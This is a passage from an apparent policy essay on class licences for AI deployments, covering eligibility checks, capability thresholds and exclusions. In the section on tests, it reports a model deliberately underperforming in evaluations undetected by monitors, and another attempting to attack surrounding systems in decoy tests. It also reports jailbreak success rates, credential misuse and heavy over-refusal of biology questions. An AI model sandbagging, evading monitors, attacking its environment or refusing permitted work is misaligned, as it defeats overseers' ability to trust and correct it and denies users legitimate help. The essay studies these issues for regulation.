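Chinese practice seems to treat fine-tuning more strictly than updates. AppInChina, a consultancy, advises in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that registration is enough only if the app's provider does not train, fine-tune, merge or materially alter the filed model. Providers can still write prompts and arrange workflows under registration. This is a consultancy's reading, but it fits the official phrase "directly call". The rule is easy to apply but rather blunt, since a shop that trains a model on 200 examples of its house style would have to file like a model developer.

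Under the EU AI Act, a provider must check a system classed as high-risk against the Act's requirements before selling it, a step known as a conformity assessment. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Another firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

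The FDA has a formal procedure for planning changes to medical devices in advance, called the predetermined change control plan. Congress put it into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In its application, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

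For software that looks for fractures in X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the software still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. Teaching it to look for tumours would need a new submission.

The US rules also guard against drift. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version it cleared before any planned changes. ControlAI's automatic approval has no such fixed point of comparison.

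Both systems deal with one product from one firm, which somebody has assessed individually. In a class licence, the regulator would have to write the plan itself, for firms it has not assessed. A shop that rents a model can't run the tests, so it would be sensible for the developer to test each new version against the one the regulator reviewed and publish the result. One test then serves every deployment. If the new version fails, deployers stay on the old one, and the developer has to keep it running or give them time to leave the class.

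Fine-tuning could follow the same pattern. If the developer hosts the fine-tuned model, it can run the standard tests before switching the model on, and a house-style adjustment that passes could stay in the class. The strict Chinese rule makes more sense when the deployer holds its own copy of the weights, because nobody upstream can test the fine-tuned model.

New tools are easier to handle than extra thinking time because a deployment usually gets them at a definite moment. The deployment leaves the class once it can do something above the limit, even if the deployer hasn't used the ability yet. Extra thinking time has no such moment, and a deployer might get a noticeably more capable system by changing one setting. A careful licence would therefore cap thinking time as well, or require the developer to test the model at the highest setting available.

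### One model in three settings

Suppose a regulator has reviewed one model, and three firms use the same version of it. A shop uses it to run a help desk that answers questions about orders. An education company sells a maths tutor built on it for children aged eight to twelve. An engineering firm gives the model an account on its internal network, where it writes and runs code without human approval.

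| Line | Help desk | Tutor | Code-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same | Same | Same |
| Use | Customer service | Education | Software maintenance |
| Tools and autonomy | Reads order records | None | Runs code unsupervised |
| Kind of user | General public | Children | Employees |
| Operator | Shop | Education company | Engineering firm |
| Chinese track | Registration | Registration | Probably neither |

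Grouping by model version would put all three deployments in one class, which is plainly wrong. Grouping by operator separates them only because they happen to have different operators, and would fail if one conglomerate owned all three. Grouping by use also separates them, but it doesn't show which deserves attention, since "software maintenance" sounds duller than "education". The most useful criteria are the tools a deployment has, which distinguish the agent, and its users, who distinguish the tutor.

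Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, read China's interim rules on generative AI as probably covering a product sold to businesses that then use it to serve the general public, such as for customer service. Putting another firm's model in one's own app also counts, and a trial version with enough testers may count too. The help desk and the tutor therefore fall under the rules. The agent with free access to a company network does not, because the rules exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. That is reasonable for rules that mainly address what the public reads, but a regulator worried about damage to networks would want nearly the opposite.

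A workable class for this model might cover deployments that use a tested version without untested fine-tuning, can read records but not change them, cannot run code, and are not designed for children. The help desk would qualify. The tutor would need its own class, perhaps identical except for conditions on what it may discuss and when it must alert an adult. The agent would need individual review, though a narrower class might later admit agents that run code only in a sealed test environment.

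Suppose the shop lets its help desk assistant issue refunds of up to $50. Issuing refunds changes records, so the deployment leaves the class. The regulator might find this too strict and raise the limit to allow small payments. But if someone tricks the assistant into issuing 2,000 refunds of $50 in one night, the shop loses $100,000, even though every payment is within the limit. The regulator would also have to limit the daily total.

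### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by applying the rules to companies. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no revenue test, so it would fully cover a laboratory that spends heavily but earns little.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than models, partly by comparing banks with drugs. Once a drug has left the factory, the company rarely does anything that makes it riskier, whereas one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Widely used AI is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on defences against new attacks. Some dangers also don't come from any particular model, such as the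 theft of a training method or an employee sabotaging the safety systems. Companies are easier to track than models, too. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten firms at the US frontier in 2025, and expected that group to change more slowly than its products.

Under this approach, a regulator would no longer have to decide what counts as a new model. Covered companies would report at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, they would disclose any major decision likely to raise capability or risk substantially, whether they call the result a new release, an update or a new product built on an old model.

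This elegantly avoids a problem of definition, but somebody still has to apply the words "major" and "substantially", and at first that would be the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that new abilities would remain hard to detect and measure. They would rather have regulators work on that problem than on the boundary between two models, and I think they are right that it is the more useful one.

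They consider the objection that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each under $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators already treat such subsidiaries as a single company, for example under the common-control tests in banking, and that with so few firms the split would be obvious. This is convincing for frontier developers, but it would be much less so for a rule about deployers, where thousands of small operators could divide themselves up without anyone noticing.

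The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose makers spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. They think company rules would still be necessary if this happened, though perhaps not enough, and that some rules about models and uses would still have a role.

Company rules of this kind have a more basic limit for class licences, because they would not apply to the shop, the education company or the engineering firm, which all spend far less than $1 billion on AI development. The rules could keep the developer under supervision between reviews, which would make its test results on new versions more believable. If one of those versions were faulty, the regulator would still need a record of which deployments ran on it.

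## Who may use a class licence, and how eligibility is checked

After defining a class, the regulator must decide what a firm has to submit before relying on the licence and who, if anyone, reads the submission. Requirements range from no submission to an outside auditor's signature.

### Four entry routes

With automatic cover, a firm makes no statement to the regulator, so it can't make a false one. If it misreads or ignores the conditions, it is operating without permission and faces the legal penalty for that. The Corps of Engineers accepts the risk of never discovering such violations for some of its nationwide permits, where a mistake damages a stretch of riverbank.

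If firms must register after they start using a class licence, the regulator at least knows who is relying on it. A firm might have 30 days to file its name, a contact, the product, the underlying model version and the class it is using. Software can check that the form is complete, but nobody checks whether the answers are true. If a model turns out to be faulty, the regulator can write to every registered firm that runs it. A false entry deserves a heavier penalty than a late one because it can stop that warning from reaching the firm.

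The most detailed proposal for an AI register, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), covers models, not deployments. Developers would register their most capable models before releasing them to the public. Each entry would include the model's size, training compute, training data and security, the results of any tests, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. The register would not require a licence or set safety standards, and its designers want it to rely mainly on information that developers already have.

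McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring other firms to use only registered models, so a developer that stayed off the register would lose its customers. Fines, set as a percentage of annual turnover, would be secondary. A class licence could build on this by requiring deployers to cite the model's register entry when they register. But a model may change every month, so updating entries every six months is too slow for this.

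A notice with a waiting period, like the one the Corps uses, gives officials a chance to review each use before it starts. A firm can usually go ahead if they don't respond in time, so the protection depends on staffing. If 20,000 notices arrive in a year and each waits 45 days, about 2,500 are pending at any time, and officials must read 80 every working day to keep up. If they manage only 40, half the uses go ahead without review, and the public can't tell which ones were checked. A firm that lies in a notice should at least lose its cover from the day it started, so that it can't use the licence as a defence.

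Certification is the most demanding route. An independent auditor examines the firm's evidence and signs a certificate, and the regulator reads the certificate and perhaps a sample of the files. This takes little of the regulator's time, but the firm pays the auditor and can look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act's licensing of auditors helps here, because a careless auditor then risks losing its licence as well as a client.

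### Criteria and how to verify them

Whatever the route, the licence needs criteria that a firm can meet or fail. Five seem plausible for AI:

| Criterion | How to verify it | Where the check is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results for the model | Rerun a sample of the developer's tests on the version the deployer names | Says nothing about tools or fine-tuning the deployer adds |
| Security of the weights | Hire outsiders to try to break in | Only concerns firms that hold a copy of the weights |
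| Incident record | Compare the firm's reports with customers' complaints and the developer's logs | A new firm has no record |
| Identity checks on customers | Send test customers with false details | A genuine customer can share an account |
| Insurance | Ask the insurer whether the policy is in force and covers AI | A policy may exclude the worst harms |

In each row, the evidence comes from someone other than the applicant or from a test the applicant doesn't control, which is safer than a signed promise. For example, OpenAI requires individuals who want fewer restrictions on security work to register a physical security key on their account. During registration, the key must supply signed information about its model, so OpenAI doesn't rely on the user's description of it.

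Most deployers rent a model and hold no weights, so their security depends on who can get into the account. Someone with a stolen login can bypass even thorough screening. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report in April that unscreened people had used a contractor's credentials to access a restricted Anthropic model.

Insurance is better than a firm's own promise to pay. Organisations that join OpenAI's security programme must cover third parties' claims arising from misuse of their access, and OpenAI removes the usual limit on their liability. Unlimited liability should worry a bank, but a company with no assets has nothing to lose by accepting it. An insurer would have to pay claims itself, so it has a reason to examine the firm before insuring it.

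### Covert tests of radioactive-materials licences

The best evidence on how eligibility checks work against a determined liar comes from the licensing of radioactive materials, which hospitals use to treat cancer and industry uses to find flaws in welds. Terrorists could use them in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses their possession in some states, and state regulators do so in the others. An international scale ranks quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5.

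The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has posed as a buyer three times. It tested individual licences and the checks that sellers make before shipping, but did not test a class licence.

Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) described the 2007 test to a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security*. Investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and to a state regulator. Nine days later an NRC examiner phoned with corrections and asked for a written promise that the company would bring its machines back to the office between construction sites. The company had no office and no construction sites, but it faxed the promise and received a licence about four weeks after applying. The state examiner said she would visit the office before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew.

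NRC guidance at the time gave examiners 12 screening criteria, such as searching for the company online, but let examiners skip them if nothing looked suspicious. The investigators then altered the licence to remove its quantity limit. Two suppliers agreed to ship machines that together would have held a category 3 quantity of radioactive material, and one offered a volume discount.

By the next test, the NRC was telling its own offices and the states to visit unknown applicants. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that investigators leased empty premises for three invented companies and did nothing to make them look like working businesses. Two applications failed because officials examined the company closely during the visit. In the third case, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got its licence. GAO again altered the licence and obtained commitments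 from two sellers that added up to a category 2 quantity. White (2016), a senior health physicist at the NRC, replied that GAO had succeeded in only one case. That is a fair description of the screening, but the one genuine licence was enough to persuade both sellers.

In the 2022 test GAO did not apply for a licence. It set up five shell companies with websites in four states and forged licences from images on the internet, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two sellers each shipped a category 3 quantity, which investigators refused on delivery. In the earlier tests investigators had stopped once sellers promised to sell. Sellers had to contact the regulator about larger quantities, but for category 3 a copy of the buyer's licence was enough. One foreign vendor contacted the state regulator anyway,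 at the risk of losing the sale. The state recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

GAO recommended in 2016 that sellers of category 3 quantities confirm every licence with the regulator. NRC staff advised against it in 2017. The agency began work on such a rule in December 2021, and in March 2024 officials still couldn't say when they would finish it.

### What the tests imply for lighter routes

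GAO made five licence applications in 2007 and 2016 and obtained two licences. It failed whenever an official examined the premises closely or insisted on seeing them, and succeeded when the official took the company's word. We can't estimate how often real fraud succeeds from five applications, some of them in states picked for being near Washington. But the result points to a weakness in registration and notice, which rely mostly on the company's word. If an examiner who reads the application and phones the applicant can be fooled, a company willing to lie can easily get past a form that no one reads.

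Light routes are still useful against honest mistakes, which are probably far more common than fraud. They suit classes in which one dishonest entrant can do only limited damage, but where one could cause a disaster, the regulator needs to check eligibility itself.

A regulator could inspect an AI product by logging in. The test accounts that Guangzhou asks for serve roughly the same purpose as a site visit, and officials can use them without travelling. The United States had about 22,000 radioactive-materials licences in 2007, close to the 20,000 deployments in the earlier hypothetical example. If one hour on the form and seven with the product were enough for each check, checking all 20,000 would take 160,000 hours, or 100 reviewers working 1,600 hours each. Checking only firms that the regulator has never dealt with, say one in ten, would take ten reviewers.

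The 2022 test also suggests checking at the point of supply. A seller of radioactive material can check a buyer only before shipping, but a developer that hosts its model handles every request. It could therefore check the deployer's registration before opening an account and again every month, and cut off access if the registration lapsed. This would add to the rule McKernon and colleagues propose, under which the customer checks the model. It wouldn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a supplier.

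### Companies that already screen their users

AI developers began checking eligibility themselves in 2026, because models that find software flaws help both people who repair software and people who attack it. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access.

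*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June. They had to meet security requirements before receiving access to the Mythos model. Anthropic chose partners whose software would cause catastrophic harm if attackers compromised it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check how it had applied its criteria.

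Inviting users could not extend access much further, because Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. In October it moved to applications. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants identify themselves, describe their security work and attest to the security controls for their tier, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Anthropic considers what the organisation does, whether its identity can be confirmed, and whether the capabilities might leak to others. It reviews every applicant for the top tier jointly with the US government, which by then also had a say in who could use these models.

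OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people who prove more about themselves. The programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier, in which OpenAI's general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, and a Red tier for organisations, which adds specialised models for tasks such as authorised break-in tests. OpenAI reviews each request before granting access and forbids customers to resell or pass on what they get. An organisation that submits false information, or fails to report a change, commits a material breach of contract, and OpenAI may end its access without a refund.

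These programmes have many features of a licence, including tiers, conditions, a duty to report changes and a power to withdraw. But they work like individual licences, because the company decides each application. They also lack some safeguards expected of a public regulator. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. When the company found an error in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their holders to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Someone who loses a public licence through an official's mistake can usually appeal to a court.

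The companies also sell the product they are rationing, so they have reason to approve good customers as well as to keep out dangerous ones. Their screening may nevertheless become part of public regulation. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, guidance on systemic risk under the EU AI Act suggests staged access and vetted users, and the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

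### Whether paperwork favours large firms

Paperwork favours large firms even under a class licence, but individual review burdens small firms more than a class licence does. Critics of licensing often object that a large firm has a legal department to fill in forms and a small one has only its founder. As a rough guide, at the low end of the Corps's cost estimates, a company with $500,000 in annual revenue would spend about 1% of its revenue on a nationwide permit and about 4% on an individual one. Both costs would be negligible for a company a thousand times larger.

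Apart from application costs, individual review also favours applicants who know the officials, where those officials have discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Glasswing's focus on software that millions of people depend on had a sound security reason, but it also favoured big companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tried to widen access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites non-profits and open-source maintainers to seek subsidised use. Individuals can also apply to either company, but only for the lowest tier. A published class licence would let a two-person firm read the conditions and know that it qualified, without having to get anyone's attention first.

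I think this reply succeeds for automatic cover, registration and notice, but not for certification. If an audit costs $50,000 (an invented figure), the company with $500,000 in revenue spends a tenth of it on the audit, and a help desk that answers questions about orders isn't worth that much. The regulator can avoid most of this cost by having the developer pay for one audit of the model and letting deployers cite it.

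Some of the criteria would also disadvantage newcomers, whichever route is used. A two-month-old firm has no incident record, may struggle to buy insurance, and looks on paper just like one of GAO's shell companies. Requiring a longer record would keep out both. A short inspection of the product by an official would tell them apart, and the regulator would bear most of the cost.

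## High-hazard uses kept out of a class licence

Class licences exclude uses, capabilities or configurations that are too dangerous for a general permission, even when the firm passes every eligibility check. The firm can usually still apply for an individual licence, and only the worst uses can't be licensed at all.

A regulator can write an exclusion by use (what the deployment is for), by capability (what the underlying model can do) or by configuration (how the firm has set it up). For a dentist's X-ray machine the three hardly differ, because the machine has one purpose, enough power for that purpose and few settings. But one general-purpose model can serve thousands of purposes, and a deployer can give it new tools in minutes, so each kind of exclusion alone misses some high-hazard deployments.

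### Exclusion by use

The EU AI Act has the most detailed lists of uses that a class licence could borrow. Article 5 bans some practices outright. The original eight bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover

- harmful manipulation by hidden or deceptive techniques,
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability,
- social scoring,
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime,
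- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping,
- inferring emotions at work or in schools,
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion, and
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 raised the number of bans to ten, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new bans cover AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

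A second list covers high-risk uses, which the Act allows under strict conditions. According to a legal article on Mondaq, AI can qualify as high-risk in two ways. AI in a product such as a medical device, toy or lift is high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. Other systems are high-risk if their purpose matches a use listed under one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The amendments postponed the start of the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns firms not to mistake this for a general pause.

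A class licence could forbid everything on the first list and require an individual licence for everything on the second. This would be stricter than the Act, which lets providers assess their own systems for most uses on the second list.

A list of uses works well for harms that come from the setting, such as unfair hiring decisions, but badly for harms that a general model can cause in any setting, which was thezvi's objection to the 2024 fast track. A recipe chatbot's official purpose stays the same even if someone persuades it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Neither EU list names weapon design or hacking, which the Act leaves to separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

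Lists also lag behind events. The Act's ban on sexual deepfakes applies more than two years after the Act became law in 2024. The Mondaq article reports that the European Commission has flagged mental health chatbots, tenant screening and tools for scams as areas the lists might later cover.

### Exclusion by capability

A regulator can instead set a capability threshold and keep any model that reaches it out of the class, whatever the deployer says the model is for. Anthropic and OpenAI already use thresholds to decide what safeguards their models need. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines the company's "High" cyber level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the "Critical" level. A model reaches either level if it meets at least one of the two parts of that level's definition.

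| Threshold | What the model can do | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as meeting it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce human expertise in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 does not meet it |
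| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions | GPT-5.6 Sol meets it |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra meets it |

Anthropic (2026) released Opus 5.5 in September and tested it without the safeguards used in its products. Experts found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that non-experts missed. These weaknesses kept it below CB-2. Anthropic still restricts the model's help with dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

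Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. One attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after announcing the result. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews and patches code but refuses requests for more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows an attack would work).

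These thresholds would work poorly as the boundary of a class licence. Anthropic treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for jobs like summarising, as meeting CB-1. Excluding models that meet CB-1 would therefore shut out a shoe shop's help desk running on Haiku. Excluding only those that meet CB-2 would admit every model Anthropic had assessed, and the first model excluded could already help someone develop a new weapon.

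A capability threshold also applies to a model, while the licence covers deployments. Anthropic offers one model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, for vetted users. Both would fall on the same side of the threshold. The regulator could test each model with its safeguards on, but it would then need to know how well they resist attempts to get round them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. If each attempt on Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915^20) of succeeding at least once. This figure is probably too high, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has filters and account monitoring behind the refusals.

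Developers can also rewrite their own thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party tracker's record, shows that Anthropic changed the CB-2 definition from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. A licence that uses a company's threshold should copy the text rather than refer to the latest version.

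### The test behind the threshold

A threshold is only as reliable as the test that shows whether a model has reached it, and these tests sometimes wrongly place a model above or below the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, which would inflate the score. It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.

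Scores can be too low if testers don't get the best out of a model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examined a test in which people and the model designed RNA sequences. It estimated that the people had two to ten times more resources, because they could work for two or three hours while the model was limited to about $50 of text. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell below CB-2, but they found that this conclusion relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of the conclusion.

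Panel size matters a lot when no tester succeeds. If all n testers fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. That limit is 63% for three testers and 26% for ten, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. Anthropic's experts write detailed judgements, which give it more information than a pass or fail, so this calculation understates the strength of their evidence. But a regulator licensing thousands of deployments on such a result should ask for a larger panel.

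Some capabilities appear only after release, when people give the model new tools or find better ways to use it. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore recommends repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information appears. Developers also revise their tests after release. In Astra's system card, its published safety report, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some tests of whether the model stays within its instructions (alignment tests) on 22 September, nearly three weeks after Astra's release. A class licence should name the version of the test it relies on and require a new result when a better test appears.

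A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it, even though they read its reasoning. OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so the result shows that it can do this, not that it usually does. OpenAI also built decoy targets to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the decoys and avoided them would get the same score.

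A high score on a clean test is good evidence that a model is dangerous, so a regulator can safely exclude it. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, so the regulator should treat admission based on it as provisional.

### Exclusion by configuration

A configuration exclusion rules out deployments with certain features. It might exclude systems that act without human approval, run code, control equipment, reach the open internet, or run with the developer's safeguards removed. A deployer can check for these in its own settings, and an inspector with a test account can check for many of them too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends that approved security customers use an isolated environment without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, keep a list of authorised targets, and review actions before they run. These recommendations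 would be easy to turn into licence terms.

A model's configuration can matter more than the capability threshold it has reached. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with the extra permissions of Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training, completed 95.0%. OpenAI places both models at the High level, so a rule based on capability thresholds would treat them alike, even though GPT-5.6-Cyber is far more useful to an attacker.

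Configuration rules, like other limits on tools, do little against harm done through words alone. A rule that safeguards must stay on works only as well as the safeguards do, and it gives no protection with an open-weight model whose user can remove them. The regulator also has to exclude features that ordinary products need. If most useful assistants can search the web, excluding network access leaves few deployments in the class, while allowing it admits agents that can reach other people's systems.

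### The call-in power and the burden of proof

All three kinds together will still miss some dangerous deployments, which the regulator can deal with through its call-in power. Suitable triggers for AI would be a worrying new test result for the underlying model, repeated complaints, or a combination of tools that nobody considered when drafting the class. The licence should require written reasons and set a deadline for the decision, because a firm could otherwise lose its business while waiting for an official to decide. In the meantime, the firm might switch off the disputed feature and keep the rest running.

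The regulator and the firm will often disagree about whether a deployment is dangerous, and if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The EU puts the first burden on the provider. As the Mondaq article explained before the July amendments passed, a system on the high-risk list can avoid strict treatment if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as doing only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people never can. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system, and must also register the system. Under Article 80 of the Act, a national authority with sufficient reason to doubt the provider's classification can then do its own evaluation, which is close to a call-in power.

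OpenAI has counted doubt against its own models. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, more than three weeks before the company concluded that the model had it. Anthropic is less consistent. It treats models as meeting CB-1 even though it finds it hard to be sure that any model does. At CB-2, where a mistake would be worse, it gave Mythos 5 the benefit of the doubt. Its June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, placed the model below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before, and estimated that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic did add broader biology safeguards.

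An invented example shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose 1,000 deployments rely on a class licence and ten are dangerous. A screening test flags eight of the ten, along with 5% of the safe ones, or about 50. Only eight of the 58 flagged deployments, or 14%, are dangerous. If the regulator had to prove that a deployment was more likely dangerous than safe, a flag alone would not be enough, and all eight would continue. If a flag justifies a call-in, after which the firm has to show that its product is safe, the regulator does 58 reviews. At 40 hours each, they would take one reviewer about a year and a half, which is worthwhile if any of the eight could cause a disaster. The burden on the 50 firms with safe products is a good reason to keep the reviews short.

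### A laboratory assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that suggests protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It runs on a general-purpose model, and university and hospital laboratories use it.

A use exclusion for weapons development would not affect the system, because the company sells it for ordinary research. The EU lists probably wouldn't either, because laboratory research is not among the eight areas and the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. The regulator could exclude all of biology, but then a student could not ask how to grow yeast.

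Excluding only the dangerous biology is also hard, because a weapons programme could ask for protocols similar to those used in medical research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom.

If the assistant runs on Opus 5.5, an exclusion at CB-1 removes it from the class licence and one at CB-2 leaves it in. Connecting it to laboratory robots would not change either result. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes researchers who gave an AI agent remote control of an automated laboratory, along with internet access and the ability to run code. In some cases the agent would outline and carry out viable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. A configuration exclusion would cover the assistant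 once it was connected to robots, and it could also cover a version sold with the biology filters off.

| Version of the assistant | Excluded by use (weapons work) | Excluded by capability (CB-2) | Excluded by configuration (robots, or filters off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, filters on, ordinary laboratory | No | No | No |
| Same, but the customer is developing a nerve agent | Yes | No | No |
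| Same as the first, on a future model above CB-2 | No | Yes | No |
| Same as the first, but filters off for virology | No | No | Yes |
| Same as the first, but it controls laboratory robots | No | No | Yes |

Each exclusion catches cases the others miss, so the licence needs all three, and a deployment that meets any one of them should lose its cover. The use exclusion is the weakest in practice, since a customer making a nerve agent will not admit it. It mainly gives prosecutors a clear offence. The regulator might also call in the first version if its customers turned out to be mostly unknown firms with no visible research.

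Capability exclusions need separate wording for narrow models. *Frontier AI Regulation* also reports that a drug-discovery system, when researchers directed it to seek toxicity, identified more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The paper leaves such systems out of its definition of frontier AI on the grounds that more targeted rules suit them. A capability exclusion that covered only general-purpose models would also miss them.

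### The cost to medicine and cyber defence

The main objection to broad exclusions is that they stop the people who would do the most good. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic had expected frustration and accepted it, because misuse could be catastrophic and holding the model back would have delayed everyone else. By August it had cut these diversions by about 85% in its own testing. Fable 5 now answered most questions about symptoms or lab results, but Anthropic still diverted those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional drug development.

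Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security workers also met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Supporters of exclusions can reply that an excluded use could still get an individual licence. The companies' screening programmes already work this way. Daybreak Red customers can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, and biologists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

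The reply is sound only if individual approval is quick and open to small laboratories. If AI licences took as long as the Corps's individual permits, a vaccine laboratory in an outbreak would wait more than eight months for an answer. Private programmes can be slow too. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme run with the US government to give life scientists its Mythos-class models. The programme had enrolled its first participants, while other biology and chemistry researchers were limited to less capable models.

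A regulator could reduce delays by licensing a laboratory for a field of work, such as coronavirus vaccines, so that it doesn't need approval for each experiment. It could also follow Anthropic and start with a wide exclusion, then narrow it as the filters improve. Both approaches need staff because exclusions, like call-ins, send deployments to individual review, and reviewing even a small share of them can take more hours than running the rest of the class.

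## Limits on the number of deployments under one licence

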